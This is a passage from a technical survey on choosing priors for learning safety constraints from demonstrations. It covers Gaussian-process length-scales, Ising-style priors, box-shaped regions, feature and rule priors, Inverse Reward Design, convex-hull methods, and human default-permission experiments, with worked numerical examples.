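The length-scale ℓ determines how far from a contact the learner's beliefs are affected. If the slope is rescaled to match, beliefs depend only on distance measured in length-scales, so the table for the one-contact example also applies to other values of ℓ. With a zero mean and a length-scale of 3 metres, the learner assigns a probability of 0.88 that a state 3 metres into the forbidden side is forbidden. If the real obstacle is a thin partition, the learner wrongly treats the room behind it as forbidden. The more dangerous error is on the permitted side, where the probability that a state 3 metres in is forbidden is only 0.12, so the learner may overlook a second obstacle there, such as a narrow post that no demonstration touched.

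If the length-scale is too short, each contact provides information only about its immediate surroundings. With a length-scale of 0.3 metres, the belief returns to about 0.5 by 1 metre behind the boundary. The inferred walls have gaps between contacts, and the inferred obstacles are hollow. If the learner also requires a margin, it may avoid the floor between two demonstrated paths.

The length-scale also implies a belief about how large obstacles are. Rasmussen and Williams explain that one way to understand it is through how often a one-dimensional process crosses a given level from below. For the squared-exponential kernel, someone moving along a line should expect to enter a new forbidden stretch this many times per unit of distance:

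Entries per unit of distance = exp(−m² / (2s²)) / (2πℓ)

With a zero mean, a forbidden stretch begins every 6.3 length-scales on average. Half the line is forbidden, so the average stretch is 3.1 length-scales long. With m = −1 and s = 1, a forbidden stretch begins every 10.4 length-scales on average, and the average stretch is 1.6 length-scales long.

A designer can also use these formulas to choose a prior from facts about a building. Suppose that about 10 per cent of the floor is blocked, and that obstacles are on average 1 metre long where a straight line crosses them. The blocked fraction gives m = −1.28 × s, which makes the average forbidden stretch 1.4 length-scales long. Since that stretch is 1 metre, the length-scale is 0.7 metres. A prior chosen this way can still be wrong, but someone who knows the building can check its assumptions.

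More often, people fit the length-scale to the data by choosing the value that makes the observations most probable. The data may not determine it. In the tutorial *Bayesian Inference of Gaussian Processes Hyperparameters*, Michael Betancourt fits simulated data from points between −10 and 10, for which the true length-scale is 5.5. He shows that the data contain no information about length-scales above 20, the largest distance between two points, so the posterior there reduces to the prior. With a uniform prior, which many people consider uninformative, the estimated length-scale reached about 10^307. A similar problem arose below the smallest distance between points. He recovered the true value only with a prior that gave 1 per cent probability to length-scales below 2 and 1 per cent to those above 10.

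The same problem can arise with constraints. If all the contacts lie along 5 metres of wall, length-scales of 10 metres and 100 metres fit them about equally well, because g would look almost the same over those 5 metres. Further away, the two length-scales give very different beliefs. With a zero mean and the slope rescaled, a state 20 metres behind a contact is forbidden with probability 0.61 if the length-scale is 10 metres, and almost certainly if it is 100 metres. A program that reports only the best-fitting length-scale hides this uncertainty. Mutoh and Heo (2025), in *Influence of Prior Distributions on Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Inference*, study how different priors for such parameters affect predictions and their stated uncertainty.

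Even a well-determined length-scale may apply only to the area that the demonstrations covered. The squared-exponential kernel depends only on the distance between two points, so it assumes that the constraint is equally smooth everywhere. Contacts along a corridor's gently curved wall would give a long length-scale, which the learner would then apply to a machine hall full of narrow pillars.

Fitting the mean to the contacts causes a different problem, because g is zero at every contact by definition. With a single contact, the best-fitting constant mean is exactly zero, so the default is 1/2 even if only 1 per cent of the floor is forbidden. With several contacts, the gradients can shift the estimate slightly, but the data still come only from boundaries and can't show how common forbidden states are. If the designer instead fixes the mean at −1, the default depends on s. It is 0.02 if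 the fitted s is 0.5, and 0.31 if the fitted s is 2. The learner has to estimate s from gradients at the contacts, whose scale is partly arbitrary, and this estimate then determines its beliefs about states far from any demonstration.

### Rewarding agreement between neighbouring cells

On a grid, a prior can express smoothness by rewarding neighbouring cells for having the same status. Chou, Berenson and Ozay used a preference of this kind in 2018 to fill in cells that they could not prove forbidden. As a probability distribution, it can take this form:

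P(C) is proportional to exp(J × number of neighbouring pairs that agree − h × number of forbidden cells)

The coefficient J sets the reward for agreement, and h sets the penalty for each forbidden cell. If J is zero, the formula gives the independent sparse prior. The formula is the Ising model, which physicists use to describe magnets. It is also a Markov random field, which means that each cell depends on the rest of the grid only through its neighbours.

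If J = 1 and h = 2.2, each cell would be forbidden with probability 0.1 without the reward for agreement. With the reward, the probability is 0.86 for a cell with four forbidden neighbours, 0.10 if two of the four are forbidden, and 0.002 if none are. The reward therefore favours filling gaps in an obstacle, which nothing in Scobee and Sastry's program did when it found only part of one.

The last figure makes isolated obstacles hard to find. Suppose D is a single pillar surrounded by permitted cells. The Bayes factor must exceed 490 before the observer considers D more likely forbidden than not. This takes about 466 walks, compared with 166 under an independent prior of 0.1. A strong reward for agreement therefore has the same drawback as a long length-scale.

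The earlier observer who linked F to A was using a prior of this kind. With only those two cells, the observer's probabilities for F, 0.7 if A is forbidden and 0.033 if it is not, are equivalent to setting J to 2.1 and h to 1.3. Suppose a row of unreachable cells leads away from A, starting with F, and the same two probabilities link each cell to the next. After the ten walks, the probabilities that the first three cells are forbidden are 0.67, 0.48 and 0.36. By the tenth cell, the probability falls to 0.11, close to the default of 0.1.

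The same coefficients have very different effects on a floor, where each cell has four neighbours. With J = 2.1 and h = 1.3, a cell with four permitted neighbours has only about a 1 in 16,000 chance of being forbidden, and the default falls far below 0.1. If h is zero and agreement multiplies the probability by more than about 2.4 per pair, a threshold physicists have known since the 1940s, most of a large grid tends to share a single status, and evidence about one cell changes beliefs about cells at any distance. The designer can set a Gaussian process's default directly through m/s, but the Ising model's default depends on J, h and the layout of the grid together, so the designer usually has to simulate the prior to find out what it assumes about a cell far from all evidence.

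## Priors that fix the shape of the forbidden region

If a learner assumes that the forbidden region is a box, it only has to find the box's position and size. On a floor, a box with sides parallel to the walls is described by four numbers, the positions of its sides, and one contact with each side determines all four. The learner can then classify every point on the floor as allowed or forbidden, however far it is from those contacts. The middle of the obstacle is classified as forbidden, whereas a smoothness prior leaves it uncertain.

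Much of this knowledge comes from the restriction itself. Of the about 34 million possible forbidden sets on a five-by-five grid, only 226 are empty or a single rectangle. Robotics researchers also use polytopes (regions with flat faces), ellipsoids and unions of several boxes. In each case a list of numbers, θ, describes the region completely, so a prior over regions becomes a prior over θ.

### Deleting what does not fit

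Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, turn such a prior into a posterior by elimination. They use the KKT conditions to find every θ under which the demonstrations would have been locally optimal. A value fails if its region contains a demonstrated state, or if it would have let the demonstrator gain from a small change of path. Failed values get probability zero, and the others keep their prior probabilities, rescaled to add up to one:

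P(θ | D) = P(θ) / (total prior probability of all values that fit) if θ fits, and 0 otherwise

If one surviving value was twice as probable as another before the demonstrations, it is still twice as probable afterwards.

The elimination rule assumes that a demonstration is equally probable under every θ for which it is locally optimal. In the room with three routes, the maximum-entropy model treats each walk round the left as evidence that the right side is forbidden too. But such a walk is locally optimal whether or not the right side is forbidden, so under elimination the probability that it is forbidden stays at its prior after any number of walks. A learner that uses elimination therefore can't mistake a habit for evidence, but it also ignores real evidence when people choose afresh each time.

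There can be infinitely many surviving values. When the forbidden region is assumed to be a union of boxes, Chou and colleagues' program repeatedly finds the largest box-shaped set of values that fit and removes it from the search, until none are left. They prove that this takes a finite number of steps and misses no surviving value.

A state is certainly forbidden if it lies in the region for every surviving value of θ, certainly permitted if it lies there for none, and undecided otherwise. The probability that an undecided state is forbidden is the total posterior probability of the values of θ that place it in the region.

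Elimination also works without a fixed shape. In the 2018 experiment by Chou and colleagues with the U-shaped region, the first demonstration alone left 11,648 possible sets of forbidden cells, or 262,144 if the program ignored trajectories that scored better on the task's objective than the demonstrator's. The three sets that survived all four demonstrations forbid one of two cells, the other, or both. If all sets were equally probable at first, each of these two cells is forbidden with probability 0.67. If each cell independently had a 0.1 prior probability of being forbidden, the result is 0.53.

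Even when the assumed shape is correct, some parameter values can't be ruled out by any amount of data. Zhang, Chiu and Chou (2025) prove this in *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions* for robots that have to avoid one another. If one rule is always looser than the others, it never affects any robot's path, so every sufficiently loose version of it fits the same demonstrations. For example, if one rule keeps robots at least a metre apart, their behaviour can't show whether a second rule requires 30 centimetres or 60.

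### An interval with an unseen far edge

Suppose that states lie along a line and that the forbidden region is a single interval. Demonstrations have fixed its near edge at 0, but nobody has approached its far edge, at an unknown distance b. Every point on the near side is certainly permitted, because the interval starts at 0 and there is only one. (The Gaussian process with a zero mean gave a probability of 0.49 that a point three length-scales into the permitted side was forbidden.)

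On the other side, a point at distance x is forbidden only if the interval's length, b, is greater than x, so the probability that the point is forbidden is the prior probability that b is greater than x. At distance 4, this is 0.60 if b is uniform between 0 and 10, and 0.14 if b is exponential with mean 2.

| Distance past the near edge | b uniform on 0 to 10 | b exponential, mean 2 | b from 0 to 10, probability proportional to length |
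|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.002 | 0 |

The last column uses a one-dimensional version of a prior in which a box's probability is proportional to its volume. Chou and colleagues compared this prior with the uniform one in an example where a demonstration had revealed every edge of a box except the top one. The planned routes were more cautious under the prior that favoured large boxes. They also point out that a uniform prior over θ does not make every state equally likely to be safe, which is why the probabilities in the second column fall with distance. The probabilities at distance 12 are zero only because of the assumption that no obstacle is longer than 10.

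Now suppose someone visits the point at distance 7, having come from the other direction. The interval must end before 7, so the probability at distance 4 falls to 0.43 under the uniform prior and 0.11 under the exponential one. Every point beyond 7 is also now certain to be permitted.

A demonstration that touched the far edge would reveal b. To request such demonstrations, the program by Qiu and colleagues samples a plausible boundary from its Gaussian-process posterior and finds the point on it where the constraint is most uncertain. It then chooses a start and a goal so that an efficient path between them would probably touch the boundary at that point.

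In the six-cell room, a shape prior can greatly change beliefs about cells for which the walks give little evidence. Suppose the cells are in a row in the order B, C, A, F, D, E, and any forbidden cells form one unbroken block. There are 21 possible blocks. If each has a prior probability of 1/120, and the remaining probability is on the room having no forbidden cells, then A and F each have a 0.1 prior probability of being forbidden, as before. After the ten walks, the maximum-entropy model raises these probabilities to 0.90 for A and 0.70 for F, and gives 0.49 for D and 0.24 for E.

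E's probability started at 0.05, and its own Bayes factor is only about 1.002. The probability rises because one of the blocks that would explain why nobody visited A extends to E. If F were at the other end of the row, in front of B, no block could contain both A and F without also containing B and C, which people have visited. The same ten walks would then lower F's probability from 0.05 to about 0.001.

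### Planning around boxes of unknown size

A robot that enters only states known to be permitted often can't reach its goal, because those states may cover little of the space or form disconnected pieces. Chou and colleagues therefore let the robot cross undecided states when the risk is worth taking, and it updates its belief about the constraints as its sensors detect obstacles.

In one simulation, a quadrotor carried a payload of unknown weight past an obstacle of unknown size. Seven unknown numbers described the constraints, six for the obstacle's edges and one for the limit on control effort. A single demonstration left the obstacle's extent in one direction uncertain and showed only that the effort limit lay between 97.85 and 100. No route could satisfy every possible constraint in the time allowed. The planner's route passed above every possible obstacle, at the risk of exceeding the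 effort limit. It violated constraints 0.54 times per run on average, compared with 9.10 for an optimistic planner that initially avoided only the states certain to be forbidden.

In a second simulation, five demonstrations revealed five obstacles in a maze but little about their size. The planner reached the goal at an average cost of 1.28. A method that entered only states certain to be permitted had a cost of 6.29, and one that explored optimistically averaged 5.51.

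Both simulations drew the true test constraints from a uniform distribution over the surviving values, which was also the planner's belief. The results are good evidence that the planner uses a correct belief sensibly, but they don't show how it would perform if real obstacles were typically larger or weren't boxes.

The experiment with a robot arm came closer to testing this. The arm had to move from below a shelf to above it, and two demonstrations had shown part of the shelf, which the program represented as one box. The arm swung round the uncertain area and hit a separate obstacle, a box on the lower shelf. No single box could fit the demonstrations, the collision and the free space that the arm had crossed, so the program switched to two boxes and planned again. The arm still reached the goal after 8.19 radians of joint movement, compared with 18.24 for a version that had neither the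 demonstrations nor the box assumption.

### When the region has another shape

Chou and colleagues compared their Gaussian process with a box-based method, which made no errors when the obstacle was two boxes but did badly on the quadrotor's tree, which consisted of three ellipsoids. The six boxes they fitted to 25 demonstrations missed the upper part of the tree. Nearly all the errors were dangerous ones, in which the method classed forbidden states as safe. The mismatch in shape may not explain the whole difference, because they stopped the optimisation for the tree after two hours.

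Adding boxes can help the learner approximate any shape more closely, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of boxes. The learner also loses much of its certainty. If two boxes explain the demonstrations and the learner allows three, the third could cover any unvisited state, so the learner cannot be certain that any particular one is permitted.

Allowing more than one forbidden piece also makes the inside of an obstacle uncertain. Suppose that demonstrations touch a forbidden region on the line at 0 from the left and at 7 from the right. If the region is one interval, everything between those points is forbidden. If it is two intervals, one starting at each contact, there may be a gap between them. If every pair of inner edges that leaves a gap is equally probable, the midpoint is forbidden with probability 0.5 in the two-interval case. The limit on the number of pieces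 therefore matters at least as much as the shape of each piece.

An assumed shape can explain every demonstration perfectly and still be wrong in places the demonstrations didn't reach. Zhang and colleagues infer constraints from the paths of robots in a local Nash equilibrium, meaning that no robot could do better by slightly changing its own path while the others kept theirs. In one simulation, their program had to represent an elliptical no-go zone with boxes. Three boxes explained the robots' paths perfectly, and they consider the result a reasonable approximation of the ellipse. They suggest adding simple shapes until the error is small enough, but this error measures only how well the shapes explain the demonstrated paths.

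Zhang and colleagues prove that any trajectory permitted under every remaining value is safe, but the proof requires the true value to be one of the remaining values. If the forbidden region is an ellipse and every candidate is a union of boxes, none of the candidates is correct. A trajectory could then be permitted under every remaining value and still cross the part of the ellipse that the boxes leave out.

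A learner that assumes the right family of shapes can still be certain and wrong if the demonstrator doesn't behave as assumed. In their 2026 work on learning without unsafe data, Zhang and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot that must not go below a certain position along a line. The learner knew this and had to find only the position of the limit, so any estimate taken as exact would leave no state undecided. The true value was −3.0. Their method, which relies on the KKT conditions, estimated −2.05 from one demonstration, so it would forbid a strip that is actually permitted. They link the error to demonstrations that fit those conditions poorly. A method that compares how often different states are visited estimated −3.99, so it would permit a strip that is actually forbidden.

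A learner can guard against assuming the wrong shape by reserving some prior probability for other shapes. Suppose that the line has a second forbidden interval, from 8 to 9, that no demonstration came near. After the visit to 7, a learner that allows only one interval gives the point at 8.5 zero probability of being forbidden. A learner that gives a second interval a 5 per cent chance of existing, and a 20 per cent chance of covering that point if it exists, puts the probability at 1 per cent. With the earlier stakes, where a shortcut saves 10 units and entering a forbidden state loses 2,000, the first learner would take a shortcut through 8.5 and the second would go round.

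## Priors over features and rules

Safety rules usually forbid kinds of places rather than particular places. A warehouse that bans its robots from wet floors also bans them from a puddle that appears tomorrow. A feature prior assigns probabilities to rules like this. In the simplest version, each feature is independently forbidden with its own prior probability, and a state is forbidden if it has at least one forbidden feature. Scobee and Sastry treat a single forbidden state as the special case of a forbidden feature that only one state has.

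Under a feature prior, evidence about one state applies in full to every state with the same feature, however far away, rather than weakening with distance as it does under a smoothness prior.

### Wet cells and steep cells

Suppose that A and F are the only wet cells in the six-cell room, and that the observer gives "wet is forbidden" a prior probability of 0.1. Nothing else can make a cell forbidden. Banning wet cells blocks the route through A, just as banning A alone did, so the ten walks give the same Bayes factor of 228:

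Odds that wet is forbidden = (0.1 / 0.9) × 228 = 25.3

Probability that wet is forbidden = 25.3 / 26.3 = 0.96

F is wet, so it is also forbidden with probability 0.96, although it lies on no route. The earlier observer, who gave F a 0.7 probability of being forbidden if A was, reached only 0.67 for F. A shared feature raises that conditional probability from 0.7 to 1, which is the case Florens and Simoni call artificial identification.

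Now suppose that A is steep as well as wet, while F is only wet, and that "steep is forbidden" also has a prior of 0.1. Either rule would explain why nobody went through A. Multiplying each prior probability by the Bayes factor gives these weights:

Neither is forbidden: 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81

Only wet is forbidden: 0.1 × 0.9 × 228 = 20.52

Only steep is forbidden: 0.9 × 0.1 × 228 = 20.52

Both are forbidden: 0.1 × 0.1 × 228 = 2.28

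The weights add up to 44.13. F is forbidden in the second and fourth cases, so the probability that it is forbidden is (20.52 + 2.28) / 44.13, or about 0.52. The probability for A is 0.98. The two features are confounded, meaning they occur together in the evidence, so the walks can't show which one matters. More walks past A would hardly help, because even if it were certain that A is forbidden, the probability for F would be 0.1 / 0.19, or 0.53.

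A single visit to the right cell would settle which explanation is right. If cell C were steep, the walks through it would show that steep ground is permitted, leaving wetness as the only explanation for A. If B were wet, the walks through it would show that every wet cell in the building is permitted.

| Features of the cells | Probability that F is forbidden after ten walks |
|---|---|
| A and F are wet | 0.96 |
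| A is wet and steep, F is wet | 0.52 |
| A is wet and steep, F is wet, cell C is steep | 0.96 |
| A is wet and steep, F is wet, B is wet | 0 |
| F has a glass floor, no other cell does, and F has no other feature | 0.10 |

In the last row, the walkers never had a chance to step on glass, so the Bayes factor for "glass is forbidden" is 1. The odds stay at 1 to 9 and the probability at 0.10.

A feature prior can also combine evidence that is too weak to matter for any single state. The Bayes factor for a feature is (1 − p)^(−N), where p is now the probability that a walker would enter at least one state with that feature if it were permitted. Suppose a building has 100 puddles on 100 separate routes, and a walker would take each route on 0.5 per cent of walks. Ten walks that miss a particular puddle give a factor of only 1.05 for that puddle being forbidden. But a walker free to step in puddles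 would step in one on half of all walks, so ten dry walks give a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, for "wet is forbidden". This raises the probability of that rule from a prior of 0.1 to 0.99.

### A property the designer never considered

The glass floor is a small version of a problem that *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies using an example with lava. An engineer, Alice, writes a reward function for a robot that must reach a target. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass, so she rewards it for reaching the target quickly and for keeping off the grass. She forgets that there might be lava, so a robot that takes her reward function literally may drive straight through it.

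Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the reward function that Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants. They assume that she is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to behaviour she would like in the environment she had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) is proportional to exp(β × expected true reward of the resulting behaviour on the training map)

Here β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. The true reward is a sum with one term for each type of terrain, and each term is a weight multiplied by the amount of that terrain on the robot's path. The training map has no lava, so the lava term is zero for every path and every reward function she might have written. The likelihood therefore doesn't depend on the lava weight. If the weights are independent under the prior, the posterior for the lava weight equals its prior, as with the glass floor.

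To act on this uncertainty, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot samples sets of weights from the posterior and chooses the path with the highest worst-case reward across those samples. In their simulations, the training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while the test maps were 5 per cent lava. The robot that planned this way reliably avoided the lava when it had an indicator for each type of terrain, whereas a robot that literally followed the written reward often entered it.

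They also tested confounded features. In one version, the robot had two sensors that agreed about every type of terrain on the training map, but on the test map, lava looked like grass to one and like the target to the other. Nothing in training could show which sensor Alice's reward should depend on, so the robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

In a harder version, no feature stood for lava. The robot received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. When the reward was a linear function of these numbers, the robot avoided lava almost as well as before, because many reward functions that fitted the training map happened to penalise lava. Every method did worse when the reward depended on a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and target cells, because the classifier sometimes labelled a lava cell as a target.

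How a robot responds to something new depends on whether it has a posterior over rewards or over constraints. An unknown reward can be good or bad. If the prior over lava's reward weight is symmetric around zero, a robot that maximises expected reward will treat lava as harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case, but they acknowledge that it would then also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

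An unknown constraint, by contrast, can only make a state worse. If the prior probability that glass is forbidden is 0.1 and the stakes are the same as before, a shortcut across glass saves 10 units but has an expected loss of 200, so a robot that simply maximises its expected total would go round the glass.

Combining worst-case planning with a posterior over constraints would discard much of the information in the prior. If the robot draws 50 samples, the chance that at least one forbids glass is 99.5 per cent with a prior of 0.1 and 39 per cent with a prior of 0.01. With 500 samples, the chance is over 99 per cent even with the lower prior. The robot's caution would depend more on the number of samples than on how likely glass is to be forbidden.

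Worst-case planning also requires a reference point when it uses rewards rather than hard constraints, because adding a constant to every reward changes which case is worst without changing what Alice wants. If the robot's starting state always counts as zero, the robot tends to stay put when it is very uncertain. If the average terrain on its training paths counts as zero, it looks for a similar path. The second choice worked best in the experiments, probably because the test maps resembled the training map.

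The method can work with many different priors. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on it, requires only a prior over true rewards and a way to approximate the posterior. The posterior for lava is then the same as the prior.

### Mixtures of demonstrated behaviour

Some methods avoid probabilities for unseen features by treating everything outside the demonstrated range as unsafe. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, do this for demonstrators who follow the same safety rules but have different goals, none of which the learner knows. Each constraint sets a limit on a weighted sum of features, added up over a whole trip. (Later steps count for slightly less, which the examples here ignore.)

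Suppose that one person safely crosses 4 wet tiles and no steep ones, and another safely crosses 4 steep tiles and no wet ones. If each wet tile adds a to a trip's risk, each steep tile adds b, and the unknown limit on risk is L, then 4a and 4b are both at most L. A trip with 2 of each has a risk of 2a + 2b, which is halfway between 4a and 4b, so it must also be within the limit. The same argument works for any number of constraints and any weighted average of demonstrated trips. These averages form the convex hull of the demonstrated feature totals, and Lindner and colleagues prove that every way of behaving whose expected totals fall inside it is safe.

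The learner treats every behaviour outside the hull as unsafe. That includes a trip with 4 wet and 4 steep tiles, which seems sensible, but also a trip that crosses neither kind, because no average of the two demonstrations has totals of zero. The learner doesn't assume that fewer wet tiles are safer. Lindner and colleagues prove that this caution is necessary to guarantee safety: for any behaviour outside the hull, some combination of rewards and constraints would make all the demonstrations optimal and that behaviour unsafe. The proof doesn't establish how likely the behaviour is to be unsafe.

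In the six-cell room, the result depends on the list of features. If the only features are "wet" and "steep", and only A and F have either, all ten walks have totals of zero. Routes through D and E also total zero, so the learner accepts them even though nobody took them. If the learner has one feature for each cell, the hull contains only mixtures of the walks through B and C, so the learner excludes A, D, E and F. Either way, the learner treats A and F alike, because the method uses the demonstrators' safety but not the detour that made A suspicious.

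The guarantee held in simulations. In grids of 100 cells, where constraints limited visits to 10 of the cells, the method always produced safe behaviour and approached the best safe result as the number of demonstrations grew. In a driving simulator, it learned from cars turning left and right at a junction and then drove straight across safely. However, it needed about 200 demonstrations to drive well. When the hull was small, the program sometimes found no acceptable way to drive, so the car defaulted to standing still before the junction.

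More demonstrations eventually remove this excess caution, provided the demonstrators' goals come from the same distribution as the goals the robot will be given. If no demonstrator has a reason to cross glass, the hull will never include it.

*Learning Symbolic Representations from Demonstration for Interpretable Agent Behavior* (Baert, 2025) also learns a safe set in feature space, but describes it with several boxes. A decision tree, which tests one feature at a time, gives the range of each feature in each box. Unlike a convex hull, a set of boxes can leave a gap between two groups of demonstrations. For example, drivers who travel at 30 kilometres an hour on some roads and 100 on others provide little evidence that 65 is acceptable on either. The number of boxes determines whether the learner accepts 65.

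### Rules that combine features

A constraint may depend on several features or on the order of events. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) gave a simulated robot a map with recharging tiles, lava, water and drying tiles. The robot started with the rules that it must reach a recharging tile and avoid lava, and it had to learn from five demonstrations that it must not recharge while wet. A list of forbidden tiles could not express this last rule, because whether a recharging tile is forbidden depends on where the robot has been.

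They wrote a small grammar that generates 930 candidate rules from the four tile colours and words such as "always", "once" and "since", and gave each rule the same prior probability. To score a rule, they compared how often the demonstrations satisfied it with how often random actions would. If all N demonstrations satisfy a rule that random actions satisfy with probability r, its score is (1/r)^N, so rules that are hard to satisfy by accident score highly. The program found the right rule in about 95 seconds. That rule applies to every recharging tile on any map with the same colours, including tiles that no demonstration came near.

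Here the preference for short rules comes from the grammar. It can't generate long rules, so they have probability zero, and the short ones all start with equal probability. Other systems look for small rules directly. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) turns the problem into a series of searches for a rule that fits labelled examples. The rule can be a small automaton, for example, which is a machine that reads a sequence of events and accepts or rejects it.

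A preference for short rules extends constraints to more states, because a rule with fewer conditions covers more of them. Suppose again that A is wet and steep and F is only wet, and that there is at most one rule, which forbids wet cells, steep cells, or only cells that are both. Each of the three rules makes the ten walks 228 times as likely as they would be with no rule. If each has a prior of 0.1, F is forbidden with probability 0.33 after the walks, because only one of the three rules covers it. Lowering the longer rule's prior to 0.01 raises that probability to 0.47, with no further evidence about F.

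Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021) extend their 2018 model in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*. Each rule is a list of clauses. A clause can require that something is always true (such as keeping away from a threat), that a subtask is eventually completed, or that one subtask comes before another. Each possible clause of the first two kinds has a prior probability of 0.8 of being in the rule, so the prior favours long lists.

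Shah and colleagues' likelihood also favours long lists of clauses, because each clause that a demonstration satisfies doubles the demonstration's probability. They also tried a likelihood that is the same for every rule a demonstration satisfies, but the posterior then favoured simple, uninformative rules with a high prior.

The table shows how much these scoring methods differ from the maximum-entropy model when applied to the room. It gives the Bayes factors after the ten walks for the rules "never enter A", "never enter E" and "never enter F", each considered on its own. The comparison with random actions assumes a walker who picks one of the five routes with equal probability.

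| How the method scores a rule | A | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy, with a known reward | 228 | 1.001 | 1 |
| Comparison with random actions | 9.3 | 9.3 | 1 |
| Doubling for each satisfied clause | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Same probability for every satisfied rule | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Doubling makes it almost certain that F is forbidden, although the walkers could not have entered it. With a prior of 0.1, the probability that F is forbidden would be 0.99. Shah and colleagues introduced doubling to replace a model of the demonstrator when nobody knows how the demonstrator makes choices. It can work when demonstrators have many chances to break each rule. In Shah and colleagues' first simulation, for instance, the threats moved to new random positions for every demonstration. But if nobody had any reason to approach a state, doubling still treats the absence of visits as strong evidence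 that the state is forbidden, when it is not evidence of a rule at all.

Doubling can also make a habit look like a rule. Shah and colleagues recorded 71 demonstrations of people setting a dinner table without touching the centrepiece. With one of their priors over orderings, the most probable rule included a false requirement to place the fork before the spoon, which people had done in all but four demonstrations. In the model, one violation cancels only about four demonstrations that satisfy the rule, so four violations were too few to remove the requirement.

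Recent systems also learn rules with exceptions. Symplex (Deane and Ray, 2025) looks for an action that its own driving policy would take but that the experts never took. A second program then searches for a logical rule that covers this example and others like it, and the system penalises every action the rule covers. In a traffic simulation, Symplex learned to stay on the road and to enter a junction only on a green light. The rule about staying on the road covers off-road places that no expert came near, which a list of individual forbidden states would have missed.

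Deane and Ray then added a pothole that a car could avoid only by leaving the road. A strict rule against leaving the road would have left the car with no way through. Symplex gives newer rules larger penalties, so the car learned to leave the road briefly and return. But because the rule is now only a penalty, the car might also leave the road in places no demonstration visited if a shortcut is attractive enough.

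### What people assume when no rule applies

A learner with a list of rules still needs a default for cases the rules don't cover. Philosophers and legal scholars distinguish a default of natural liberty, which permits anything not explicitly forbidden, from one of residual prohibition, which forbids anything not explicitly permitted.

In 2018, Shaun Nichols and Gerald Gaus tested which of these assumptions people adopt. They told participants about a farm with only two rules for its mice. Some participants read that mice were allowed in the red barn and the yellow barn, and others read that they were allowed in neither. When asked about a green barn that the rules did not mention, participants who had learned permissions tended to think it was forbidden, while those who had learned prohibitions tended to think it was permitted.

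In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 80 adults. On a scale from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible), those who had read permissions rated the green barn 1.93 on average, and those who had read prohibitions rated it 5.74. In *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, Gaus and Nichols report the same pattern in a related series of experiments.

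People seem to favour the liberty default. In the 2018 experiments, participants who learned one permission and one prohibition still tended to assume that a new action was permitted, although less so when it might be harmful. A designer could copy this by assigning unfamiliar features a low probability of being forbidden, and a higher one to those that look dangerous.

Nichols and Gaus attribute the results to what people assume about teachers. A teacher who knows the rules and wants to be helpful will choose informative examples. In a building with 100 rooms, it is easier to list the 2 closed rooms if the other 98 are open, and the 2 open rooms if the other 98 are closed. The kind of rule the teacher chooses is therefore evidence about the rooms they don't mention.

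This matters for constraint learning because a demonstration, like a permission, shows one thing that is allowed. People who learn only from permissions tend to treat everything else as forbidden, as Lindner and colleagues' method does. But this inference depends on the demonstrator having chosen what to show. Someone walking to a door takes a convenient route and isn't trying to show which parts of the floor are allowed. The experiments therefore support treating whatever wasn't shown as forbidden much more for deliberate lessons than for recordings of everyday activity.

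People's inferences also vary with the wording of the rule and with age. When Stegall and colleagues told 40 other adults that mice must visit the red and yellow barns, their average rating for the green barn was 4.02, not clearly above the midpoint of 3.5. The adults were more definite that the green barn was not forbidden. Children aged four to six drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of rule.

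### Features missing from the list

With a feature prior, a learner can only infer prohibitions that its list of features can describe. Suppose the walkers avoided A because of a low ceiling, but the learner's list contains only "wet" and "steep". If A, B and cell C are all dry and flat, the learner can't tell them apart. People visited B and C, so the learner is certain that A is permitted too. Even if 100 walks all missed A, which would happen by accident less than once in 10^23 times, the learner would still assign zero probability to A being forbidden.

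The mistake is harder to notice if A is wet. The learner then infers that wet cells are forbidden, with a probability of 0.96 after ten walks and near certainty after 20. It needlessly avoids F, which is wet but has a normal ceiling, and is certain that it may enter a dry cell with a low ceiling. More walks past A make it more confident in its rule, because the rule predicts them correctly.

These methods depend on the list of features, as the papers generally acknowledge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably none of the reward functions it considered would represent the true one well. Lindner and colleagues name access to suitable features as one of their method's main limitations, and Shah and colleagues assume that the learner already has all the properties it needs.

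A designer can soften the problem by leaving some probability for causes that aren't on the list. Suppose A and F are wet, and each cell also has a prior probability of 0.01 of being forbidden for some reason of its own. The ten walks then raise the probability that F is forbidden to 0.89 instead of 0.96, because something other than water may explain why nobody entered A. If A is instead dry and flat like B and cell C, the probability that it is forbidden rises from 0.01 to 0.70, so the learner can at least discover that something is wrong there. But a reason specific to one cell doesn't carry over to others, so every other unvisited cell with a low ceiling and no evidence of its own stays at 0.01 until someone adds ceiling height to the list.

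## Neural networks and the priors they carry unstated

A designer who can't list every relevant feature can give a neural network raw measurements instead. In the highway task from *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner receives 78 numbers at each step, including the car's speed and its distances to nearby vehicles. The learner has to discover, for example, that the speed must stay below 40 metres per second. No grid of cells could cover a space with that many dimensions, so a network takes a state and an action and returns φ, the probability that the action is permitted in that state.

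The network returns a value for every possible input, even those far from the training data. Its values for those distant inputs serve as a default that nobody chose. Whatever prior the method's equations contain, these values come from the network's architecture, its starting weights, the training samples and any penalties added during training.

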